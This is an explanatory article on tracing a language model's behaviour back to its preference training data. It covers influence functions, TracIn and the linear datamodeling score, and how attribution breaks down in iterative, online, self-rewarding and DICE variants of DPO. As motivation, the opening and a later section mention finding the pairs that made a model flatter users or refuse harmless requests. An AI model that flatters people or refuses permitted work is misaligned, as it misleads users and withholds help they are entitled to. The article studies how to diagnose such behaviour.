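# Tracing model behaviour to training data when preference data are regenerated each round: iterative and online direct preference optimization

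## What do preference optimization and data attribution each do?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes language models on comparisons. Given two responses to the same prompt, the model learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to something a trained model does. Applied to DPO, it could help identify which comparisons made a model flatter its users, for example, or refuse harmless requests. This is hard even when the data stay fixed during training, which is the setting both methods were first developed for. It is harder in iterative and online DPO, where the model being trained writes the responses it will learn from next.

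### Training on pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and write its probability distribution as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, the winner) and the other rejected ($y_l$, the loser). The *judge* supplies the labels. The original method used people as judges, but a reward model or another language model can also fill this role. DPO also needs a *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a fixed copy of a model, normally the one that training started from. The loss measures how far the policy has moved from this reference model.

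Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a shortcut. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for straying from the reference model. That penalized problem has a known solution. The best policy takes each response's reference probability, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around expresses the reward through the policy:

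$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, a sum over all possible responses, which is hopeless to compute. Luckily nobody has to. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how comparisons arise from underlying scores, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss on the policy itself, with no reward model anywhere. For one pair it is

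$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log-ratio $s(y)$ measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Training minimizes the average of $\ell$ over all pairs.

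In an invented example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response names Canberra and the rejected one names Sydney. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18, which makes the wrong answer about seven times as likely as the right one.

| Stage of training | Log-probability, Canberra | Log-probability, Sydney | Margin $m$ | Loss | $\sigma(-m)$ |
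|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Later | −18 | −26 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Much later | −15 | −43 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The last column matters because of the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient descent pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. For the Canberra pair, that weight is 0.05 at the start, 0.027 once the margin reaches 1, and less than 0.005 at a margin of 3. If the policy had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −1, the weight would be 0.073. A pair therefore has the most influence while the policy ranks it wrongly, and very little once the margin is wide. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive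 version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, which measures the chosen response's gain relative to the rejected one, so lowering the loss doesn't always make the chosen response more likely. Log-probabilities of −22 and −30 would give the same margin of 1, and the same loss, as the −18 and −26 in the table, although Canberra would then be *less* likely than when training began.

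The chosen and rejected responses in a pair seem to matter unequally, even though the gradient gives them equal and opposite weights. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat the two responses as independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ (chosen) and $\pi_l$ (rejected), and show that the policy with the lowest loss is proportional to $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Two sets of rejected responses therefore lead to much the same policy if they differ only where chosen responses are rare. Consistent with this, their experiments found that better chosen responses consistently improved performance, while changing the quality of the rejected responses had little effect when the chosen ones were held fixed.

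In the original DPO method, developers collect all the preference pairs before training begins. They either sample responses from the reference model and have people label them, or reuse a public dataset. The policy then trains on these pairs, which Rafailov and colleagues call an offline dataset.

### Removing an example and training again

The most direct way to find out what the Canberra pair did to the finished model is to delete the pair, repeat the training and measure how a chosen behaviour changes. The behaviour is written $f(\theta)$ and might be the loss on a test prompt or the log-probability of a flattering reply. The change in $f$ is the *leave-one-out effect* of the pair. The definition is simple, but computing the effect takes a full training run per example.

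Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an estimate from robust statistics into modern machine learning that avoids the retraining. Let $L(z_i, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z_i$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the old minimum the average gradient was zero, so the extra weight leaves an unbalanced pull of $\epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The weights shift by some amount $\Delta$ until the rest of the loss pushes back equally hard. For a small shift the push back is $H\Delta$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Balancing the two gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Removing an example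 from an average over $n$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and a last multiplication by the gradient of $f$ turns the shift in weights into a change in behaviour:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Estimating a mean provides a simple check of the formula. The mean $\theta$ of 100 numbers minimizes the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$ over the numbers $z$. If the mean is 3 and one of the numbers is 13, the gradient for that number is −10 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting it will change the mean by −10/100, or −0.1. The true change is −10/99, or about −0.101.

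Reading from right to left, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the pull the example still exerts at the trained weights, which is small if the model already fits it well. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points, because the weights move little in directions that would sharply raise the loss on those points and much further in directions where that loss is flat. $\nabla f$ then picks out the part of the change that affects the behaviour in question. In a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognizing a test 7, when many of them were harmful.

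Sign conventions differ between data attribution papers. Koh and Liang's score is the effect on test loss of giving a training example more weight, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Other papers report the effect of removing the example, which flips the sign. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper uses before they can interpret its list of "top" examples.

The link to DPO is a substitution. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) puts the DPO gradient in the place of $\nabla L$, so that a pair enters through the *difference* between its chosen and rejected gradients. The force $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ comes along too, and the formula evaluates it at the end of training. By then the Canberra pair, at a margin of 3, carries a tenth of the force it had at the start, however much the model learned from it on the way. (The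 inverse Hessian can partly make up for this, since the loss is also flatter where margins are wide.)

Koh and Liang tested influence estimates for logistic regression on handwritten digits by retraining after deleting each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one test image. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. But the derivation requires a strictly convex loss and weights at its minimum. A large neural network meets neither condition, and its Hessian may not have a usable inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual fix, which replaces the Hessian with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix that is always invertible, then approximates that matrix to reduce the computation.

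The repair changes what the influence estimate means. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar learning, treats them as approximating the "proximal Bregman response function" in neural networks. This is roughly how the trained model's parameters would shift if one example's weight changed while penalties kept the parameters and the model's other outputs close to their original values. That is a reasonable quantity to estimate, but it differs from the effect of retraining the model.

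A more basic worry is whether high-scoring examples are related to the behaviour at all. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) split a corpus into sentences that contain some property, such as reflexive pronouns or a particular fact, and sentences that do not. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing the property, checked that the models had learned the property from those sentences, and tested whether those sentences received high influence scores. The top-scored examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property, and the proportion that did varied with the phenomenon, the model's size and the approximation. A high score is therefore a reason to examine an example, but not proof that the example taught the behaviour.

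### Following the training run

TracIn drops the Hessian and adds up what happened during training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), who proposed it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single step. If the model takes a step of size $\eta_t$ on example $z$, the weights change by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$, and to a first approximation the loss on a test example $z'$ falls by $\eta_t \nabla L(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$. The score is the sum over every step that used $z$:

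$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

A positive product means that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so training on $z$ also lowered the loss on $z'$. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. On a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss per step.

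For preference pairs, summing influence over the course of training, as TracIn does, makes a visible difference. Suppose training used the Canberra pair at exactly the three stages in the table, with the same step size and equally well-aligned gradients each time. The forces were 0.05, 0.027 and 0.005, so about 60 per cent of the pair's TracIn score would come from the first stage. An influence function computed at the end uses only the last force.

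Storing every step is impractical, so the usual version sums over a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that this may reduce accuracy.

TracIn also estimates something slightly different from the leave-one-out effect. In its idealized form, with one example per step, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in test loss over training. TracIn therefore divides the actual fall in loss among the examples, while the leave-one-out effect compares the actual result with the result of training without one example. The difference is clearest with duplicates. If a dataset contains the Canberra pair twice, each copy's leave-one-out effect may be close to zero even if the two together taught the model the answer, because deleting one copy leaves the other. TracIn gives each copy a share of the credit.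 Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, which seems fair for someone who wants to know where a behaviour came from, but less so for someone deciding what to delete.

A plain sum of this kind also leaves out how a change at step 10 alters the steps after it. A related method, SGD-influence, includes these later effects, but it assumes stochastic gradient descent, the simple update rule in the derivation above. Developers train nearly all current models with AdamW, an optimizer that carries momentum from step to step and rescales the update of each weight separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this mismatch affects the estimates. They dropped an example from a single training step, continued training, and compared the true effects with the estimates. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the rank correlation was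 between 0.37 and 0.48 with the SGD formula and between 0.73 and 0.84 with one derived for AdamW. For fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B, the AdamW formula's correlation was lower, at 0.67 with the lowest learning rate they tried and only 0.28 with the highest. Larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run.

### Grading the estimates

Single leave-one-out effects are tiny and noisy in a large model, so researchers usually test attribution methods on groups of training examples. The standard measure is the *linear datamodeling score*, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) defined in *TRAK*. To compute it, researchers draw many random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and train a model on each. For a given test example, the method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its attribution scores for the training examples in that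 subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and observed outputs across the subsets, averaged over test examples. If a method ranks four subsets A, B, C, D and retraining ranks them A, C, B, D, the correlation is 0.8.

Park and colleagues preferred this score to inspecting the top-ranked examples, which is subjective, and to side tasks such as finding mislabelled data, which a method can do well without predicting what retraining would do. They estimate that the score requires training between 100 and 500 models, which takes a lot of computing.

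By this measure, most methods did poorly on neural networks for years. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) then computed the influence function exactly, by differentiating through the whole training run instead of approximating a Hessian at the end. When random 1 per cent subsets of the data were dropped, its predictions for an image classifier correlated at 0.96 with the retrained models' losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model trained on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. Extrapolating from an infinitesimal change in an example's weight therefore seems sound, at least for small deletions, and the earlier errors seem to have come from the approximations. The exact method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and it fixes the random seed and the order of the data to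 predict one particular model. The older methods predict an average over seeds, so testing them against a single run lowers their scores somewhat.

Randomness in training lowers even a perfect method's score, because retraining on the same subset with a new seed gives a different model. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this noise divides the measured correlation by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance and $R$ is the number of retrainings per subset. (The result is derived for ordinary correlation and then converted to ranks.) The paper estimates $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With the usual five retrainings, a perfect method would therefore score only about 0.77 on the first and about 0.96 on the second. Scores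 from different tasks are not directly comparable unless they have been corrected for noise.

A high score also doesn't show that a method gets the size of effects right. The score depends only on ranks, so a method that overstates every effect tenfold scores the same. And because it is based on sums of individual examples' attribution scores, it misses effects that examples have only in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with eight groups of data in which a nonlinear predictor's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes of retraining, while sums of individual scores drawn from the same predictor had a correlation of 0.39.

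### The other examples stay put

All of this assumes that removing one example leaves every other example unchanged. The assumption is so natural for a file of labelled data that it is easy to miss. Deleting the Canberra pair, for example, doesn't change the next pair's prompt, its responses, or which response is labelled chosen.

The leave-one-out effect assumes that removing one example leaves the others unchanged, because the second training run uses the same $n-1$ remaining examples. In the influence function, only the weight on $z$ varies, and the Hessian is computed from the losses of examples whose text and labels do not depend on that weight. TracIn uses the gradients and batches from the training run that took place. Park and colleagues state the assumption explicitly for the linear datamodeling score, where a model's output depends only on the chosen subset once the training set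 and learning algorithm are fixed.

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, satisfies the assumption that the training data are fixed, because the preference pairs are complete before training begins. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe that influence functions and TracIn both depend on this assumption, and that neither has a term for how later data depend on earlier data.

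## What changes in the training data from one round to the next?

Iterative DPO splits training into *rounds* instead of using one fixed set of preference pairs. In each round, the current policy writes new responses, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs before it writes the next set. Deleting the Canberra pair from the first round can therefore change which pairs exist in the second. How far such a change can spread depends on the method, because each version of the loop updates some components and keeps others fixed.

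### One round, step by step

A typical round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the judge score the responses.
4. Keep the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and throw the rest away.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, then use the trained model to write the next round's responses.

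Suppose the policy answers the question about Australia's capital four times: with a full sentence naming Canberra, the bare word "Canberra", "Melbourne" and "Sydney". A sensible judge ranks them in that order, so the full sentence is the chosen response and "Sydney" the rejected one, and training makes "Sydney" rare. If the same prompt comes up again, all four samples may name Canberra, and the best and worst may differ only in how wordy they are. The new pair would then train the policy on style rather than geography, even though the prompt and the judge are the same.

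### A judge that stays the same

The name "iterative DPO" comes from *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about a rival loss function. Xu and colleagues took a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations, and trained it on 10,000 human-labelled pairs. This model then wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further instructions. A fixed reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst for each instruction became a new pair. For the second round, the researchers started again from the fine-tuned model and trained it on the human pairs and the new pairs together. The win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose from 50.2 per cent after the first round to 53.6 per cent after the second. Both rounds began from the same weights, so the gain presumably came from the data, although the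 second round had more pairs as well as newer ones.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, developed a fuller recipe for open-source developers. Collecting human labels every round would have cost too much, so they used a reward model trained on public preference datasets instead. Each of the three rounds used 20,000 prompts from a pool of 60,000. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, half of them at a higher sampling temperature for variety, and the researchers paired the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. They dropped the pair if the two responses were identical, so the number of pairs also depended on the policy's output.

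AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a system's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. After a correction for response length, the final model won 31.3 per cent of these comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 22.5 per cent.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a loop much like this one as standard practice, typically with a different subset of the prompts in each round. The Canberra prompt would then not return, though other geography questions might. The paper also notes that this is expensive because every round requires generating and labelling new responses.

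A fixed reward model would rank the same two responses the same way in round three as in round one, so the labels change between rounds only because the responses change.

### New pairs at every step

Each round of iterative DPO still trains on a fixed batch of preference pairs, which go out of date as the policy moves away from the model that generated them. Online DPO avoids this by treating every training step as a new round, with newly generated pairs.

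In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes two responses to each prompt in a batch of 128 at every step. A separate language model judges which response is better, and the policy takes a gradient step on the results. The judge scores each pair in both orders and averages the scores, because language-model judges can favour a response for its position. In most of the experiments, the policy was a small PaLM 2 model and the judge a large one. The judge and the reference model stay fixed during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version closer to iterative DPO. The policy writes several responses at every step, and a reward model selects the best and worst.

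On a summarization task, human raters preferred the online model's output in 64 per cent of comparisons and the offline model's in 8 per cent, with ties making up the rest. Fresh pairs alone don't seem to explain this improvement. The source of the labels also differed, because humans labelled the offline pairs and a large language model labelled the online ones. When Guo and colleagues used a judge as small as the policy to label the online pairs, online DPO won only 36 per cent of comparisons with offline DPO, according to another language model, Gemini Pro. Human raters scored the two about equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5.

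*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the online objective in a form that makes the difference from ordinary DPO easy to see:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ (y_w,\,y_l)\sim\pi_{\theta_-}}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $m_\theta$ is the usual DPO margin, and $\theta_-$ is the weights of the model that generated the responses. In online DPO, $\theta_-$ changes at every step. In iterative DPO it changes once per round, and in offline DPO it never changes.

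The policy's weights affect both the loss and the choice of responses, but Guo and colleagues differentiate only the loss. Each update treats the current pair of responses as fixed and ignores how different weights would have produced a different pair. The updated model still generates the next pair, so the training data depend on the weights even though no gradient accounts for this.

### The policy as its own judge

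In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) also used the policy as the judge. They showed the model a response and prompted it to write a short justification and give a score out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Because the judge is the model being trained, the labelling rule can now change between rounds.

The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. One set held 3,200 instructions with good human responses. The other held 1,630 examples of judging responses, which an early version of the model had written. Yuan and colleagues kept only judgements whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had. They then used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama 2 70B on both sets, and called the result M1.

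M1 then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, unless those scores tied. DPO on these pairs turned M1 into M2, and DPO on pairs that M2 generated and judged turned M2 into M3. The paper counts three iterations, but the first is ordinary fine-tuning, so only two used DPO.

| Model | New training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings |
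|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,200 human responses | Not reported | 65.1% |
| M1 | The same responses plus 1,630 judging examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| M2 | 3,964 pairs that M1 wrote and judged | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| M3 | 6,942 pairs that M2 wrote and judged | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The win rates in the table are not corrected for length, and the last column gives the share of response pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people did. In direct comparisons with GPT-4 as the evaluator, M2 beat M1 55.5 per cent of the time and lost 11.7 per cent, while M3 beat M2 47.7 per cent of the time and lost 12.5 per cent. M3's responses were on average more than twice as long as M1's, and Yuan and colleagues accept that this may have helped its results. Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning.

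The improvement in judging attracted attention because the self-generated pairs contained no examples of it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the instructions for judging better. But most of the improvement came from the judging examples in the seed data, which added 13.6 percentage points of agreement, while the two rounds of DPO together added 3. Among responses to which the model gave full marks, the share that people had also ranked highest fell slightly, from 44.3 per cent for M2 to 43.2 per cent for M3.

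An ablation in the paper's appendix left out the 1,630 seed examples of judging. The model then did not always give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give mostly converged on 4. From the same number of prompts, the first DPO round had 541 pairs instead of 3,964, and the second had 429 instead of 6,942. An attribution method working from a fixed list of pairs could not represent this effect of the seed examples on later data.

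The prompts were more stable because a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote them in advance. But it generated them from eight demonstrations at a time, six of which came from the seed instructions, so deleting a seed example could still have altered the later data.

The best-known successor, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also trains the policy to judge. In addition to scoring responses, the model compares pairs of its own judgements and picks the better one. The chosen and rejected judgements become preference pairs, which are used alongside the usual pairs of responses. The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct continually over four rounds, with 5,000 prompts per round, and trained the judge only in the first two.

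The method also pairs responses differently, to keep them from growing longer each round. It takes the shortest of the responses that score close to the top as chosen, and the longest of those that score close to the bottom as rejected. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 per cent for the original Llama model to 39.4 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for self-rewarding training with the same length control.

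That comparison also tests whether self-rewarding models become better judges, and its results are less clear than the original paper's. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the self-rewarding model's agreement with GPT-4 was 56.5, 52.7, 55.7 and 53.0 per cent over the four rounds, with no upward trend. Agreement rose from 55.2 to 64.4 per cent when the pairs were instead made up of the responses the model rated best and worst.

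Other successors change what the model scores. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a response's reward as its log-probability under the current policy. Training fits the difference between two responses' rewards, without labelling either response as chosen or rejected, so it favours responses that were already likely under the policy.

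### The last round as judge

DPO provides another judge with almost no extra work, because a trained policy implies a reward equal to $\beta$ times a response's log-ratio. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this implicit reward to label the next round's pairs, in a method called DICE.

They begin with a model that has already been through DPO on human preferences. If $\pi_t$ is the policy after round $t$, the judge in that round scores a response by

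$$r_t(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters and $\alpha$ sets a penalty for length. For the first round, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the reference model from the original DPO training. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest scores become the pair.

Apart from the length penalty, this judge gives higher rewards to responses that the last round made more likely. In the earlier example, training raised Canberra's log-probability from −20 to −18 and lowered Sydney's from −18 to −26. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.8. A response whose probability had stayed the same would get a reward of zero, however likely it was.

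If the labels were probabilistic and followed the Bradley–Terry model, and training reached its optimum, the next round would repeat the last one's changes. The optimal policy is proportional to its reference model times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and in DICE the reference model is the previous policy, so the result is proportional to $\pi_{t-1}\cdot(\pi_{t-1}/\pi_{t-2})$. Every log-probability would move by the same amount as before, apart from rescaling. Canberra's would go from −18 to about −16 and Sydney's from −26 to about −34. DICE uses only the best and worst responses and stops after 300 steps, so its rounds will not match the formula exactly.

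Chen and colleagues add two corrections. The first is a length penalty. Without it, chosen responses in the first round averaged 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, so they tune $\alpha$ to bring the average difference close to zero. The second is experience replay, which mixes in pairs from the original human dataset because training only on self-judged pairs might reinforce the model's existing errors. In one series of experiments, an equal mix of old and new pairs worked best. With replay, the same human-labelled pair can be used for training before the first round of DICE and again in later rounds.

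Over two rounds, one model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7 to 19.0 and then 20.7 per cent, and another's rose from 18.2 to 25.1 and then 27.6 per cent. Prompting the same models to judge, as in self-rewarding training, gave smaller gains, and the first model's win rate fell in the second round. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

### What each method refreshes

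The table compares the methods' main experiments. "Fixed" prompts come from a pool that training does not change, even if each round uses a different part of it. "Refreshed" starting weights come from the end of the previous round.

| Method | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Judge | Reference model | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed (one round) |
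| Iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues | Fixed | Refreshed, human pairs kept | Refreshed for new pairs | Fixed | Not stated | Fixed |
| Iterative DPO, Dong and colleagues | Fixed | Refreshed | Refreshed | Fixed | Fixed | Refreshed |
| Online AI feedback, Guo and colleagues | Fixed | Refreshed every step | Refreshed every step | Fixed | Fixed | Refreshed every step |
| Self-rewarding, Yuan and colleagues | Fixed | Refreshed | Refreshed | Refreshed | Not stated | Refreshed |
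| DICE, Chen and colleagues | Fixed | Refreshed, human pairs mixed in | Refreshed for new pairs | Refreshed | Refreshed | Refreshed |

The last column separates two kinds of training. In *continual training*, each round starts from the weights that the previous round produced. In *restarted training*, every round starts from the same initial weights, so earlier rounds affect later ones only through the data.

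Xu and colleagues restarted training each round. They state this for their own loss function and say they ran iterative DPO the same way. A human-labelled pair from the first round could still influence the final model, both because it was in the second round's training data and because it had helped shape the model that generated the new pairs.

Dong and colleagues chose continual training to save time. Earlier work had restarted training each round on all the pairs collected so far. Carrying the weights forward halved the training time, and they saw no loss of performance. This saving suggests that each round trained mostly on its newest pairs, although their published algorithm also lists the older ones. With 20,000 pairs per round, three restarted rounds would process 120,000 pairs in total (20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000), while three rounds on new pairs alone would process 60,000.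 The two designs differ for attribution even if their benchmark scores are equal. With restarts, a first-round pair is used in all three rounds. If continual rounds use only new pairs, it is used once and can affect later rounds only through the weights or the data they generate.

Whether to replace the reference model each round is a separate choice. Dong and colleagues carried the weights forward but kept the original reference model, whereas DICE updates both. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes replacing the reference model as typical and warns that this carries one round's errors into the next round's objective.

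Replacing the reference model also changes how strongly each pair affects training. When a round begins with the policy as its own reference model, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of $\beta/2$, or 0.05 in the Canberra example. Under the old reference model, a pair whose margin had already reached 3 would start with a weight below 0.005. Training can therefore give full starting weight to preferences the policy has already learned.

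In theory, fixing the reference model and updating it each round produce different policies over many rounds. Suppose the judge's rewards $r$ never change and every round reaches its optimum. With a fixed reference model $\pi_0$, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$ after any number of rounds. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the policy after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(Tr/\beta)$. A single round would give the same policy if $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for straying from $\pi_0$, were divided by $T$.

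*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) includes both continual and restarted loops, each with the round's starting model as the reference. In its DPO loop, the previous round's model always supplies the chosen response and the initial model always supplies the rejected one, with no judge comparing them. In the restarted runs, the two personality traits tested did not grow stronger over the rounds.

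## What goes wrong when later data depend on earlier data?

Suppose a developer has run three rounds of iterative DPO and wants to know how the Canberra pair, used in round one, affected the final model. The developer can easily delete the pair and repeat round one, but must then choose the data for round two. One option is to reuse the round-two pairs saved from the original run, which the retrained model did not generate. Another is to have the retrained model generate new pairs.

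### Two ways to remove a pair

The *frozen-data effect* of a preference pair is the change in the final model's behaviour when the developer deletes the pair and reuses the recorded data in every later round. The *regenerated-data effect* is the change when the developer deletes the pair and, in every later round, the model trained without it generates new responses for the judge to label. The two effects are equal if all the data exist before training begins, because nothing is regenerated.

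Both have published definitions. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, remove an example from the one training step that used it, then replay every later batch unchanged. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, study online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. They also remove one record from one step, but then let the altered model collect its own data. Both definitions apply to a single use of an example. If a loop replays the same human-labelled pair in three rounds, each use has its own effect. An influence function computed at the end doesn't separate these effects, because it gives identical examples the same score regardless of when they were used.

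The two effects can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that after round one all the model's answers name Canberra, so the responses in the round-two pair from the same prompt differ in wordiness. If the developer deletes the Canberra pair and freezes the rest, no later pair corrects the mistake. The final model still answers "Sydney", so the deleted pair looks indispensable. If the altered model instead writes its own round-two responses, it answers "Sydney" again, the judge rejects that answer, and the model learns the capital one round late. The regenerated-data effect is close to zero.

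Which effect matters depends on what the developer plans to do. Someone who wants to drop pairs from a saved dataset and retrain on the rest needs the frozen-data effect. Liu and colleagues, for example, collect several rounds of data, use their scores to discard the records that seem most harmful, and repeat the same rounds on what remains. Someone deciding whether to include a source of pairs the next time the whole loop runs needs the regenerated-data effect, as does an investigator asking whether the model would have become sycophantic without a certain pair.

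### Four routes from one round to the next

A round has four inputs: the starting weights $w$, the sampled responses $Y$, their labels $c$ and the reference model $\rho$. Training turns them into new weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = F(w,\, Y,\, c,\, \rho)$$

In DICE, which uses the policy's own implicit reward as the judge, all four inputs depend on the policy $\theta_t$ that the previous round produced. Other loops keep some of these inputs fixed.

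Responses and labels are discrete and partly random, so it helps to average over them. Let $\bar F(w, s, j, \rho)$ be the average result when a model with weights $s$ writes the responses and a judge with weights $j$ labels them. If deleting an early pair has shifted $\theta_t$ by a small amount $\Delta_t$, the chain rule gives the shift one round later:

$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx \left(\frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial j} + \frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial \rho}\right)\Delta_t$$

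Each term is a route by which the change can travel.

| Term | Route | What carries the change | When the route is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\partial \bar F/\partial w$ | Optimization effect | Starting weights | Every round restarts from the same weights |
| $\partial \bar F/\partial s$ | Sampling effect | Which responses the model writes | The data are frozen |
| $\partial \bar F/\partial j$ | Labelling effect | How the judge labels given responses | The judge is fixed, or the data are frozen |
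| $\partial \bar F/\partial \rho$ | Reference effect | The model from which the loss measures departure | The reference model is fixed |

Freezing the data therefore blocks two of the four routes. When training restarts each round with a fixed reference model, those two are the only routes, so a pair used only in round one has a frozen-data effect of exactly zero on later models, even if it determined most of what the model wrote for round two.

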